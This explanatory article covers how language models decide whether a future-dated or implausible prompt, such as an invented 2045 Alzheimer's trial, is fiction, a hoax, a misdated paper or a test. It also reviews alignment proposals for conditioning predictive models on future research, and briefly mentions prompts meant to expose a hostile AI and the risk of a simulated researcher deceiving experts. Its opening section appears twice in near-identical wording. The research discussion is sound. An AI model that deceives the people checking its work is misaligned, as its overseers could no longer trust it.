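# How language models interpret counterfactual, future-dated or implausible prompts as fiction

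## How a language model works out what kind of text it is continuing

A language model is a computer program that takes a piece of text, called the prompt, and produces more text to follow it. Most people know language models through chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which answer questions. That ability grew out of the simpler skill of continuing a text. To continue a text well, a model has to work out what kind of text it is, since a lease continues differently from a limerick. The kind of text is usually clear, but a few prompts leave it very uncertain because they describe a world unlike ours or carry a future date.

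Take a prompt that consists of these three lines and nothing more:

> Restoration of memory in advanced Alzheimer's disease: a phase 3 trial
>
> Abstract: In 1,904 patients, a single course of treatment returned memory scores to the normal range within six months. The benefit lasted through three years of follow-up.
>
> Published March 2045

Nobody has run this trial, and March 2045 is more than eighteen years away. The model will still produce a next word, and which word depends on whether it treats the three lines as the start of a medical paper, the opening of a science fiction story, a joke, or something else.

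### Prediction and conditioning

In pre-training, the first stage of building a language model, a developer feeds the model the beginning of a document and adjusts it to give a higher probability to the token (a word or piece of a word) that actually comes next. The developer repeats this across an enormous collection of books, news articles, code and forum threads. Learning to predict text this way teaches the model a lot. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a worked solution to 347 × 28, which a model can't reliably continue without knowing how to multiply. Similarly, continuing a story about a man whose former colleague asks him for a reference for a job they both want takes some grasp of what the man wants.

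A trained language model assigns a probability to every possible next token after any stretch of text. Conditioning means fixing that text and asking what is likely to follow, which happens with every prompt.

A few words are often enough to indicate the type of text. Almost any plausible continuation of "Preheat the oven to 180°C and" belongs to a recipe, and "Dear Sir or Madam, I bought an oven from your shop and" probably begins a letter of complaint. Neither prompt states its document type, but the training data contain many recipes and letters of complaint that open in similar ways, so the model predicts text of the same kind.

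A formula puts the same thing exactly:

P(continuation | prompt) = Σ over document types of P(type | prompt) × P(continuation | type, prompt)

The vertical bar means "given". The first factor is how likely each type of document is, given the prompt, and the second is how likely a document of that type is to continue in a particular way. Multiplying the two for every type and adding up the products gives the probability of the continuation. The first factor, P(type | prompt), follows from Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence. It is proportional to how common the type is, multiplied by how often documents of that type open with these words.

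In an invented example, 98 percent of the documents containing the oven phrase are recipes and 2 percent are novels. The heading "Chapter One" appears directly above the phrase in one in a thousand of those recipes and one in ten of the novels. When a prompt includes that heading, the weight for a recipe is 0.98 × 0.001 = 0.00098 and the weight for a novel is 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.002, so the probability of a novel rises from 2 percent to 67 percent. If "grease" is the next word in a fifth of the recipes and a fiftieth of the novels, its probability drops from about 20 percent to about 8 percent.

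The model writes one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the text it conditions on. If it happens to sample "grease", the probability that the text is a recipe rises from 33 percent to 83, and a few more words like that will make it nearly certain. The same prompt can therefore produce a recipe on one run and a novel on the next, while each run stays internally consistent.

The formula above describes how a good predictor behaves; no model keeps an explicit list of document types. The best-known version of the formula comes from *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021), which sets out to explain why a model can pick up a task from a handful of examples in its prompt. Given "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and then "Marie Curie was", the early model GPT-3 puts its highest probability on "Polish",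 although nobody trained it to complete such lists. The paper's explanation is that Wikipedia biographies usually run from name to nationality to occupation, and a model that has learned to recognize biographies will recognize the pattern here too. Instead of document types, the paper uses "latent concepts", hidden properties that govern how a whole document unfolds.

The Einstein prompt is a strange text, since no biography jumps from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". Xie and colleagues proved that, in a simplified setting, a model can still infer the right concept with enough examples, as long as each example adds more information about that concept than the unnatural jumps take away. The weight on every other concept then shrinks exponentially as examples accumulate. They also trained small models on artificial data generated from five concepts. In one setting, accuracy rose from 60 percent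 for a 4-layer network to 85 percent for a 16-layer one, so larger models were better at finding the concept. The learning failed when the prompts came from concepts absent from the training data.

That last result is relevant to our Alzheimer's paper because the training data contain no genuine documents from 2045. But it comes from toy models, so it can't support a strong conclusion. Xie and colleagues also suggest that a model might handle some new concepts by recombining parts it has already learned.

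Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) later tested a real model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. They reduced the choice to two concepts, a target personality (such as a narcissist) and everything else, and filled the prompt with up to 128 yes-or-no answers of the kind that personality would give. With only two concepts, the log odds of the target after the prompt equal the log odds before it plus a term for how much better the target accounts for the prompt. This predicts an S-shaped curve, in which extra examples change little for a while and then behavior flips quickly. Llama's behavior followed such a curve, and the fitted equation matched its answers on held-out data with a correlation of 0.98.

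I think this is at most good support for the general shape of the account. The fit needed a correction under which the evidence in the prompt grows more slowly than the number of examples, and an ideal Bayesian reasoner would not need that correction if the examples were independent. The evidence also concerns personalities rather than document types.

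## How a language model works out what kind of text it is continuing

A language model is a computer program that takes a piece of text, the prompt, and produces more text to follow it. Most people know language models through chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which answer questions. That ability grew out of a simpler one, continuing a text. To continue a text well, a model has to work out what kind of text it is, because a lease continues differently from a limerick. This is usually clear from the prompt, but a few prompts leave a lot of doubt because they describe a world unlike ours or carry a future date.

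Take a prompt that consists of these three lines and nothing more:

> Restoration of memory in advanced Alzheimer's disease: a phase 3 trial
>
> Abstract: In 1,904 patients, a single course of treatment returned memory scores to the normal range within six months. The benefit lasted through three years of follow-up.
>
> Published March 2045

Nobody has run this trial, and March 2045 is more than eighteen years away. The model will still produce a next word, which will depend on whether it treats the three lines as the start of a medical paper, a science fiction story, a joke, or something else.

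### Prediction and conditioning

Language models learn by predicting text. In pre-training, the first stage of building one, a developer feeds the model the beginning of a document and adjusts it to give a higher probability to the token (a word or piece of a word) that actually comes next. The developer repeats this across an enormous collection of books, news articles, code and forum threads. This teaches the model a lot. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a worked solution to 347 × 28, which nobody can reliably continue without knowing how to multiply. Similarly, continuing a story about a man whose ex-colleague wants a reference from him for a job he is also after requires some grasp of what the man wants.

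A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token after any stretch of text. Predicting what follows a particular text is called conditioning on that text, and every prompt gives the model a text to condition on.

A language model can often identify the type of document from a few words. Nearly every plausible continuation of "Preheat the oven to 180°C and" belongs to a recipe, and the likely continuations of "Dear Sir or Madam, I bought an oven from your shop and" are complaints. Neither prompt includes the word "recipe" or "complaint", but the model can identify the type from the wording because its training data contain many recipes and letters of complaint, which tend to open like this.

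A formula puts the same thing exactly:

P(continuation | prompt) = Σ over document types of P(type | prompt) × P(continuation | type, prompt)

The vertical bar means "given". The first factor is the probability that the prompt comes from a particular type of document, and the second is the probability that a document of that type would continue in a particular way. The probability of the continuation is the sum, over all types, of the product of these two factors. By Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, the first factor, P(type | prompt), is proportional to how common the type is multiplied by how often documents of that type open with the prompt.

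Suppose, for illustration, that 98 percent of the documents containing the oven phrase are recipes and 2 percent are novels. Suppose also that the heading "Chapter One" appears directly above the phrase in one in a thousand of those recipes and one in ten of those novels. Multiplying each share by the frequency of the heading gives 0.98 × 0.001 = 0.00098 for recipes and 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.002 for novels, so adding the heading raises the probability that the text is a novel from 2 percent to 67 percent. If "grease" is the next word in a fifth of the recipes and a fiftieth of the novels, the heading lowers its probability from about 20 percent to about 8 percent.

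The model writes one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the text it conditions on. If it happens to sample "grease", the recipe's share of the probability rises from 33 percent to 83, and a few more words like that will make a recipe nearly certain. The same prompt can therefore produce a recipe on one run and a novel on the next, while each run stays consistent with itself.

Developers don't give a model an explicit list of document types; the formula above describes how a good predictor behaves. The best-known version of the formula comes from *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021), which tries to explain why a model can pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt. Given "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and then "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 puts its highest probability on "Polish", although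 nobody explicitly trained it to learn from examples. The paper's explanation is that Wikipedia biographies usually give a person's name, then nationality, then occupation, and a model that has learned to recognize biographies will recognize the pattern in the prompt too. The paper's version of the formula replaces document types with "latent concepts", hidden properties that govern how a whole document unfolds.

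The Einstein prompt differs from ordinary text because no biography jumps from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". Xie and colleagues proved that, in a simplified setting, a model can still infer the right concept if each example adds more information about it than the unnatural jumps take away. The weight on every other concept then shrinks exponentially as the number of examples grows. They also trained small models on artificial data generated from five concepts. In one setting, accuracy rose from 60 percent for a 4-layer network to 85 percent for a 16-layer one. Learning from the examples in the prompt failed when they came from concepts absent from the training data.

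That failure is relevant to the Alzheimer's prompt because the training data contain no genuine document from 2045. But it occurred in toy models, and Xie and colleagues suggest that a model might cope with some new concepts by recombining parts it has already learned.

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) tested the idea on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. They reduced the choice to two concepts, a target personality (a narcissist, say) and everything else, and filled the prompt with up to 128 yes-or-no answers that the personality would give. With two concepts, the log odds of the target after the prompt equal the log odds before it plus a term for how much better the target accounts for the prompt. This predicts an S-shaped curve, in which extra examples change behavior little at first and then flip it quickly.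 Llama's answers followed such a curve, and the fitted equation matched them on held-out data with a correlation of 0.98.

This is good support for the general shape but not much more. The fit needed a correction that makes evidence grow more slowly than the number of examples, and personalities are also different from document types.

### Base models, assistants and the training cutoff

A base model is a language model that has only been pre-trained. Given the Alzheimer's prompt, it continues the text from "March 2045". Most people never use a base model, because developers train it further to produce an assistant model. Anthropic (2026), for example, describes pre-training Claude Sonnet 5.5 on large, diverse datasets, then giving it substantial post-training to make it an effective assistant.

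Even without post-training, a base model will act as a rough assistant if the prompt is a dialogue between a user and a helpful AI, with the AI's next line left blank. One early prompt of this kind began with fourteen sample conversations. Marks and colleagues argue that post-training refines the AI character in the dialogue and that the model still works by predicting text, though they are unsure how complete this account is. If they are right, the formula still applies to an assistant, but the text to continue is now a conversation in which a user has pasted in three lines about Alzheimer's disease. If they are only partly right, findings about base models may not carry over to assistants.

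Both kinds of model have a training cutoff, the date after which the training data contain little or nothing. The cutoff is not perfectly sharp. Anthropic's documentation page *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) lists a "reliable knowledge cutoff", up to which the model's knowledge is most extensive, separately from a "training data cutoff". Both fall in June 2026 for that model, but they are five months apart for the older Claude Haiku 4.5. Pre-training and post-training data can also end at different times. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on AI-written code, reports that Nemotron 3 Ultra's pre-training data end in September 2025 and its post-training data in May 2026.

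A model's knowledge cutoff can also be measured by testing the model. *FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) uses 200 multiple-choice questions for each month from January 2023 to September 2026, all about financial facts that first became public that month, to find the month where a model's accuracy stops falling. OpenAI gives 16 February 2026 as the knowledge cutoff of GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model's measured accuracy started to slip after November 2025 and reached its floor only in June 2026. A model's knowledge therefore tapers off gradually, in this case over about seven months.

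A future-dated prompt appears to have been written after the model's training cutoff. Many are genuine, such as a prompt that includes that morning's news. A prompt dated nineteen years past the cutoff, or one that reports a medical result nobody has obtained, is less likely to be genuine.

### Four readings of a strange prompt

There are, roughly, four things the Alzheimer's prompt could be. Each gives the continuation a different character, and a made-up sentence shows the flavor.

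- **Fiction or a hoax.** Somebody in the present invented the paper, to tell a story or to fool people. "Nobody at the institute ever asked what had become of patient 1,905."
- **An ordinary present-day text with an odd detail.** The paper is real, or at least normal, and the date is a typing error or a quirk of formatting. "Approved antibody treatments slow the decline of patients with early disease but do not reverse it."
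- **A real text from the future, or from another world.** The trial took place and the date is right. "We enrolled patients between 2039 and 2041, after the two smaller trials had established a safe dose."
- **A prompt or a test.** Somebody wrote the three lines in order to see what would come next. "Question 1: Give two reasons to doubt that this abstract is genuine."

It can be hard to tell from the output which reading produced it. A novelist may well include a convincing mock paper with enrollment figures, so a continuation that looks like a methods section could come from the fiction reading as easily as from the future one. Under the formula, a model might also put some weight on all four readings, and different runs would then follow different ones.

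For an assistant model, the prompt-or-test reading starts out more likely than the others, because the three lines did arrive as a message from a user. The assistant can still treat the paper as real, write a story around it, or point out that the date is still in the future.

### Papers from a better-informed future

The question arose among people working on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their makers and users intend. Some of them hoped to use a text predictor to write research. A predictor produces likely continuations rather than the best ones, so asking it for an alignment paper gets, at most, the sort of paper people write now. Getting a better paper would require conditioning the predictor on a better author or on a world where more is known.

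In his 2022 essay *Conditioning Generative Models*, Adam Jermyn starts with a prompt that introduces Alice, "the world's best alignment researcher". But Alice may just be overconfident, so Jermyn adds that she has proved 132 theorems and attaches the proofs, which makes real mathematical ability much more likely. Proofs of known theorems still cannot show that she is much more capable than the best humans. In the next version, she has solved 47 open problems, and three proof-checking programs and seven respected researchers have confirmed the solutions.

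Another of the essay's prompts leaves out Alice and describes a history in which humanity bans research into more capable machine learning in the year 2000, treats chips with more than 10,000 transistors as controlled substances, and spends 2 percent of GDP on alignment. This continues for two thousand years. In the year 4000 researchers produce a textbook presented as a solution to alignment, and others spend a century checking it. The prompt ends with "The contents of the textbook are:" for the model to continue. Discussion of *Training goals for large language models*, an essay published the same year, turned to an alignment textbook from 100 years in the future. The 2045 paper is a smaller version of the same request.

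Jermyn acknowledged that the plan assumes a model that predicts text well whatever the prompt describes, and that without one most of the exciting uses become much less plausible. Generating several textbooks from slightly different histories, comparing them, and running their proofs through a proof checker gives some protection. But a proof checker cannot make the model write a textbook if the most likely continuation is a novel about one. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023), the main early statement of the problem, takes up this difficulty.

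## The case that a paper dated 2045 will be continued as fiction

Hubinger and colleagues compare pre-training to learning from a camera. The camera stands for every step between the world and the training data: people write things, some of the writing reaches the internet, a crawler collects part of it, and a developer filters the result. A good predictor learns what this camera tends to record. It treats a prompt as text the camera has recorded, and has to infer what kind of world would have produced that text.

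A prompt can therefore specify what was observed without establishing what is true. Hubinger and colleagues borrow an example about a diamond in a vault. Someone who can predict the security footage perfectly still doesn't know whether the diamond is safe, because a thief might have taken it and put a screen showing the diamond in front of the camera. Similarly, the line "Published March 2045" doesn't establish when a paper was written, because anyone can type now the same line that a journal would print in March 2045.

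If the Alzheimer's abstract appeared in the training data, it could have been written in 2045, or someone today could have written it and given it a false date. The training data only contain documents from before the cutoff, so a good predictor will strongly favor the second explanation. Hubinger and colleagues' best guess was that models in early 2023 already continued future-dated text as if it were a present-day article claiming to be from the future. People today who write up a trial from 2045 are usually telling a story or joking.

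Their example is a document titled "The Definitive Alignment Textbook (with endorsements)". Someone who wants a model to produce real alignment research might well start a prompt with this title. But it would also suit an April Fools' Day post on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers publish, and a parody would include the endorsements too. The more impressive the document a prompt describes, the harder it is to avoid this problem. If nobody alive could write the definitive textbook, a present-day document with that title probably doesn't contain one, and a model that predicts present-day documents will write something else.

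Hubinger and colleagues held this view with moderate confidence. They based it on their impressions of how GPT-3.5 wrote and on an informal test with dated newspaper articles. They also gave a reason to doubt it, which is that training data span many years, so a model could reasonably expect the collection to include later documents. They considered the confusion with fiction a minor problem for their approach because they thought enough extra evidence in the prompt would resolve it.

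One commenter in the 2022 discussion of an alignment textbook from 100 years in the future was more pessimistic. The commenter felt sure that the forum already held an essay posing as a blog post from five years ahead, searched the site for "from the future", and found that the first result was a writing game. The commenter asked why a model would go far outside its training data to write the textbook when those data already contain people pretending to be from the future. The essay's author agreed that prompting a model trained on human text probably wouldn't be enough, and had conceded in the essay that a date in the prompt can't distinguish a text written in 2030 from one by somebody pretending to live in 2030.

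The entries in the game *Wikipedia articles from the future* are sober in style. The opening post argues that inexperienced science fiction writers tend to produce speculative encyclopedias anyway, so they may as well admit it and write encyclopedia entries. One player describes a "quantum computing winter", which ends when a theorem of 2030 and an experiment of 2031 rule out large quantum computers. Another entry has numbered citations, labelled "fake references" in a note at the bottom. A third player took Wikipedia's article on same-sex marriage in the United States, moved the dates forward by about fifty years, and changed the subject to marriages of more than two people. A model that continued the Alzheimer's abstract this way would produce fluent prose with footnotes but no medical research behind it.

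### Who puts a future date on a document

Novelists probably supply the most text set in the future. *Generative AI & Fictionality* (Roland and So, 2026) cites a finding by the journalist Alex Reisner that about a third of the roughly 170,000 books in the training set of Meta's LLaMA model are fiction, though only some of those will be set in the future.

World-builders, who invent detailed fictional settings, are a second source. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) lists fandom.com among the most frequent domains in Common Crawl, the public archive of web pages that most developers draw on. The site hosts fan-written encyclopedias of fictional worlds, many with dated histories that run centuries into the future. Some games involve academic writing. In Peaky Midwest Games' *[CITATION NEEDED]*, the players are far-future archaeologists who have to agree on a conference abstract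 about our own time.

Satirists use the same forms. One entry in the Wikipedia game treats "fan fiction" as a historical term from an age of "commercial censorship", its author's term for copyright law. Another player recalls that in 2008 the German computer magazine *c't* asked for magazine covers from 2033 and got more than 100.

Forecasting falls somewhere between fiction and argument. Kokotajlo (2021) announced a two-day online workshop for writing and criticizing vignettes about the future, and said that participants needed neither literary merit nor realistic views. But most forecasters who write about 2045 date the document to when they wrote it, so the date needs no explanation.

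Cranks and hoaxers want readers to believe their dates. The best-known case is probably "John Titor", who posted on internet forums in 2000 and 2001 claiming to be a soldier from 2036.

An ordinary paper could also be dated 2045 by mistake, since a typo or a scanning or formatting error can turn 2025 into 2045. Some real papers are correctly dated in the future. *Sealed bets on emerging research topics* (2026) reports that a snapshot of PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers, contained records dated 2027 because journals release articles before the official publication date. Early release can explain a date a few months ahead, but not a date of 2045.

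Nobody seems to have counted how many documents each of these groups contributes. The closest evidence is in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026), which counts how often each year from 1900 to 2100 appears in phrases like "In 1960" in the published training data of OLMo 2. The most frequent year is 2008 in the first stage of pre-training data and 2010 in the second. The paper also counts the verbs that directly follow phrases like "In 1960 there". In the second-stage data, 2024 is the first year for which "is", "are" and "will" outnumber "was" and "were". So people who mention later years seem mostly to be looking ahead to them, and few write as though those years had passed. But these counts don't distinguish documents dated 2045 from documents that only mention 2045, such as climate forecasts.

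Studies of genre, conversely, leave out dates. Johnson, Ash and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data*, scored about 13 million passages from the open corpus Dolma on qualities such as conflict, emotion and how firmly a passage places the reader in a particular time. They say the narrative content of such corpora had hardly been studied before. Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Organize the Web*, used a classifier to sort a cleaned Common Crawl corpus into 24 formats, such as academic writing, tutorials and question-and-answer forums, but did not sort it by date.

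A developer's choices can substantially change the mix of formats in the training data. Wettig and colleagues worked out which mix would best prepare a model for MMLU, a question-answering test of broad knowledge, and it contained extra academic writing. FineWeb-Edu, a filter that keeps pages with high educational value, shifts the mix in a similar way. Two models trained on differently filtered data could therefore start with quite different odds for the format of the same prompt, before accounting for its date.

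### The odds, worked through

Without a count, the best anyone can do is pick numbers and see what follows from them. The numbers here are invented for illustration.

Suppose the training data contain 1,000 documents with a publication date far in the future. Of these, 800 are fiction or satire, 150 are hoaxes or the work of cranks, 50 are ordinary papers with a wrong date, and none comes from the future. A prompt then opens with a dry abstract, complete with equations and references. Suppose 2 percent of the fiction and satire, 10 percent of the hoaxes and crank work, and 80 percent of the ordinary papers open this way. As in the oven example, each type's weight is the number of documents times the share that open this way, and the weights total 71.

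| Type of document | Number | Chance of opening this way | Weight | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiction or satire | 800 | 0.02 | 16 | 23% |
| Hoax or crank paper | 150 | 0.10 | 15 | 21% |
| Ordinary paper, wrong date | 50 | 0.80 | 40 | 56% |
| Real paper from the future | 0 | 0.80 | 0 | 0% |

Based on the date alone, the text was 80 percent likely to be fiction. The sober style cuts that to 23 percent, which largely avoids a short story. But the probability has moved to an ordinary paper with a wrong date, and such a paper would report what researchers know today. Whoever wrote the prompt may not notice, because the result looks like science and is dated 2045.

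The last row stays at zero whatever the style, because zero multiplied by any likelihood is still zero. Even if one of the 1,000 documents really came from the future, its weight would be 0.8 and its share only about 1 percent. The real-future reading would need about 89 such documents, on top of the original 1,000, to reach even odds.

The Alzheimer's prompt is a harder case than the one in the table because it reports a result that nobody has obtained. Suppose that half the stories and half the hoaxes make a claim this dramatic, compared with one in fifty ordinary papers, and that the claim is independent of the style. The weights become 8, 7.5 and 0.8, which gives fiction 49 percent, hoaxes 46 percent and the ordinary paper 5 percent. The style had raised the odds of present-day science, but the breakthrough lowers them. If we added one real paper from the future, also with an even chance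 of making a dramatic claim, it would get about 2 percent.

This seems to be the best version of the case for fiction, because it doesn't assume that the model judges style poorly and it explains why a prompt writer can't get a 2045 paper by adjusting the tone. A modest abstract will tend to produce a present-day paper, while an ambitious one will tend to produce a story or a hoax. The argument is weakest in the first column of numbers. If a developer or a prompt writer could get the model to give the future row a nonzero value, the rest of the calculation would change.

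### Better prediction

By this argument, stronger models may do worse than weaker ones for someone who wants science from 2045.

A weak model may continue the Alzheimer's abstract as a medical paper because it gives the date little weight and has learned from many texts that begin with a title and the word "Abstract". A stronger model uses more of the evidence. Reports of real phase 3 trials normally name the treatment, give a registration number and describe how the comparison group fared. The three lines in the prompt do none of this, and each omission is a small hint that somebody made the trial up. The third column of the table gives the true odds for the documents, which a weak model has learned only roughly. As the model improves, it should get closer to those odds, including the zero in the last row. In Xie and colleagues' toy experiments, the larger networks were indeed better at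 inferring the right concept.

Hubinger and colleagues also point out that as AI systems get better, an impressive text becomes stronger evidence that an AI wrote it. In 1990, the record of an exceptionally strong chess game would have implied exceptional human players, but by 2022 it almost certainly implied a computer. A model trained on recent data could therefore attribute a brilliant paper to a present-day AI as well as to a present-day human.

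Hubinger and colleagues also suspect that detecting a fake is easier than making one. Some things are easy to check but very hard to produce, such as the prime factors of a very large number. A real paper from 2045 might well contain such things, for instance a measurement that later experiments would confirm, and nobody writing a prompt today can supply them. The researchers think that if the text is improbable enough, a model may conclude that somebody wrote it as a prompt to extract a prediction. This is the fourth reading set out earlier, and it gets more likely as the prompt gets more ambitious.

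Whether better prediction strengthens the effect depends on what the model learns about the camera. If it learns a strict time limit, the argument holds. It could instead learn that developers keep extending their data, and leave some room for documents newer than any it was trained on. That would be sensible for a date a few months past the cutoff, since the next round of training data will contain such documents. But a paper dated 2045 would be nineteen years newer than the rest of the data, and a good predictor seems unlikely to allow for a gap that large.

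### Machine-written text and prompt logs

Hubinger and colleagues expected AI-written text to become more common in training data, which would raise the chance that an AI had written any given article. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) ran AI detectors on 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, corrected for the detectors' errors, and estimated that about 24 percent of pages in August 2026 contained text that an AI had written or edited. The share was near zero before 2022. It grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

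The share of pages written or revised by AI is 27.5 percent on the sites with the fewest important links pointing to them, such as those of small businesses and local clubs, and 11.6 percent on the most central sites. It is also lower on .edu and .gov pages than on .com pages, so a developer whose filters favor universities and official bodies will probably take in less AI text. The 24 percent figure includes pages that a person wrote and an AI revised, so it overstates how much of the web AI has written from scratch.

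Nobody has measured how much of this text carries a future date, but it is easy to produce, and there are still no real documents from 2045. *COSMIC 1001* (2026) describes a system that generates "future news" about space exploration and takes its style from a reference collection of 278,973 pieces of science fiction text in English and Chinese. Each page of such news posted on the open web adds to the first row of the table.

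AI-written documents can also weaken the link between sober style and sincerity. For *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), researchers generated almost 15 million synthetic documents about AI systems in made-up situations, some written as science fiction and others as research papers or textbook chapters. These went into training data for a study, so they aren't evidence about the web at large, but they show how easily invented content can now appear as academic writing. If such documents raised the chance that an invented document opens with a dry abstract from 0.02 to 0.05, the weight for fiction in the table would go from 16 to 40, and fiction and the ordinary paper would tie at 42 percent each. A sober style would then do much less to keep a model from treating the prompt as fiction.

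The largest public prompt logs, which record what people type into chatbots and usually the replies, contain a lot of fiction. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh, 2026) studied more than 500,000 English conversations with ChatGPT from the public WildChat collection and found that over a third involved generating fiction, including original stories, role-play and fan fiction. In more than 30 conversations, one user asked for versions of the same time-travel story, about a news editor who goes back to 1994 to stop her parents' marriage.

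The sample isn't typical of chatbot users, because people volunteered their conversations through one website and heavy users account for much of the fiction. But the bias matters less than it would in a study of human behavior, because public logs like this one can end up in training data. Hubinger and colleagues also suggested that a model that predicts the internet faithfully might predict that an odd text most likely comes from a database of prompts.

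That would add a row to the table. Suppose we add 200 logged prompts to the 1,000 documents, and a fifth of the prompts open with a dry abstract that the user has pasted in or made up. Those prompts would have a weight of 40, the same as ordinary papers, so the two groups would each have a 36 percent share, and fiction and hoaxes would each have 14 percent. In a log, a chatbot's reply follows the prompt. The reply will sometimes be a summary or a correction and sometimes, if WildChat is any guide, the rest of the story.

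## The case that a model can be brought to take such a prompt seriously

A model has reason to treat a paper dated 2045 as fiction, because its training data contains no real papers from that year and anyone can type a false date. A prompt writer can try to counter this with better evidence that the date is real, and a developer can change the training so that a future date is more informative. Hubinger and colleagues, who described most of these methods, thought it quite likely that developers could train models to predict the future even if models don't do so by default.

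### More evidence in the prompt

The easiest method is to add supporting documents to the prompt, which needs no new training. Fiction about a paper from 2045 rarely includes the other documents that would exist if the paper were real. To keep a model from taking their example textbook for an April Fools' joke, Hubinger and colleagues would add copies of the web page from several days other than 1 April, technical analyses by other people, news reports from reliable outlets, and endorsements with cryptographic signatures, which are very hard to forge. For the Alzheimer's paper, a prompt writer might start with the trial's registry entry from 2039, then add an editorial, a letter complaining about the comparison group and a newspaper report on the price, and put the paper's title last.

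Bayes' rule gives the effect of each added document on the odds. Suppose a predictor starts at 10,000 to 1 against a 2045 paper being real, and a critical letter accompanies 90% of real papers of this importance but only 9% of invented ones. The letter is ten times likelier if the paper is real, so it improves the odds to 1,000 to 1 against. But the documents aren't independent, because someone who has invented a letter will readily invent an editorial too. If half of such people would, and 90% of real papers have an editorial, the editorial improves the odds by a factor of only 1.8. At that rate, reaching even odds would take about twelve documents after the letter. If the predictor starts at zero probability, as in the last row of the earlier table, no number of documents will help.

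Hubinger and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", and it replied that "there is no single solution". When they put "ARC Technical Report" before the title, after an alignment research group, and added the heading "Introduction", the model wrote an introduction announcing a full solution. These additions changed the type of document it produced, but it announced a solution without providing one, and the researchers pointed out that nobody could tell whether this was the model's best attempt. They had originally used a future date in this example but dropped it after further tests left them unsure that it had any real effect.

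The 2022 essay *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment* explains how such prompts are meant to work. A prompt describes a property that the world may or may not have, and the model samples from the worlds that have it, in proportion to how likely they are. For example, if a prompt introduces an excerpt from the last public broadcast before an asteroid strike, a strong enough model should account for how society had changed by then and when communications would fail before the impact.

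The essay also describes how this can go wrong, using a scene from a *Harry Potter* fan novel. A character sets up a time-travel experiment so that the only consistent outcome should be a note containing the right password, but the note that arrives could instead tell him not to mess with time. Similarly, the most likely world in which everybody praises a 2045 Alzheimer's paper might be one where the paper is an undetected fraud.

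Adam Jermyn ran into the same problem with his imaginary researcher Alice in *Conditioning Generative Models*. If the prompt only includes a report that experts have confirmed her proofs, she might have deceived the experts. He proposes first asking her for some of the proofs and checking them. This works for mathematics, but nobody can check a phase 3 trial just by reading its results. A commenter on the essay also doubted that a model would simulate a world at all, since AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape without simulating how it folds.

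Adding evidence can also make a prompt less convincing. Jermyn gives as little detail as possible in prompts meant to expose a hostile AI, because every detail is another chance for the AI to notice something wrong, and the model will fill the gaps with whatever is most probable. The same applies to a prompt meant to pass as real. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a video that subtly violates the laws of physics, which a model might take for a scene from an animated film. An invented editorial could easily contain a similar mistake.

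### Tags for date and source

In the second method, a developer tags every training document with its true date and web address, and the model learns how the tags relate to the text. A user can then write a tag with a 2045 date and a medical journal's address, and let the model continue.

The tag is better evidence than a date in the text because the developer writes it. A hoax that claims to come from 2045 would have a tag from 2026, so the model can learn that tags are reliable while dates in the text are sometimes false. A 2045 tag rules out all the stories, hoaxes and misdated papers in the earlier table, but it also rules out every other training document, because none has that tag. The formula then can't be applied, and the output depends on how the model extrapolates from tags with earlier dates. Fiction no longer has an advantage, but the model won't necessarily produce a realistic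 forecast instead.

Hubinger and colleagues suggest inserting the tags at random points in the text, with the date and address in random order. A user could then open a tag anywhere and have the model fill it in, which would test fairly directly how the model reads a prompt. After the Alzheimer's abstract, it might fill in the address of a journal or of a fan-fiction site. The researchers also want developers to commit to using only genuine tags in training. Users could still put false tags in prompts, as long as the model has learned to predict its training data rather than any text it might be given.

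Developers have tried adding web addresses to training text because this makes training more efficient. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes a model trained with each document's address in front of it for the first 90 percent of training and without it for the last 10 percent, so that the model would also work on text without addresses. The model matched a standard one with 33 percent less data. Putting wikipedia.org in front of a prompt reduced toxic output, and even an invented address, factquizmaster.com, steered the model.

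The invented address is the closest of these to a 2045 tag, since neither appeared in the model's training data. But the address contains familiar words, "fact" and "quiz", that suggest a kind of website, whereas "2045" only indicates a later year. *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that the site's name and the rest of the address both contributed to the benefit, while the "https://" at the start didn't, although it drew most of the model's attention. The site's name usually indicates format and quality, so it is probably the part that would best distinguish a journal from a story.

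*URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) compares URLs, quality scores and topic labels as tags, and uses the tags to steer what a model writes. Classifier-free guidance can strengthen this kind of steering by comparing the model's predictions with and without a tag and exaggerating the difference. With a date tag, this would exaggerate whatever the model associates with later years, right or wrong.

Tags also have a drawback. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) reports experiments on artificial text generated by formal grammars, in which models trained with tags were worse than ordinary ones at inferring a document's hidden properties from a short untagged prompt, though they caught up when the prompt was longer. A model trained with tags might therefore be worse at working out what the three-line Alzheimer's prompt is, unless the user supplies a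 tag.

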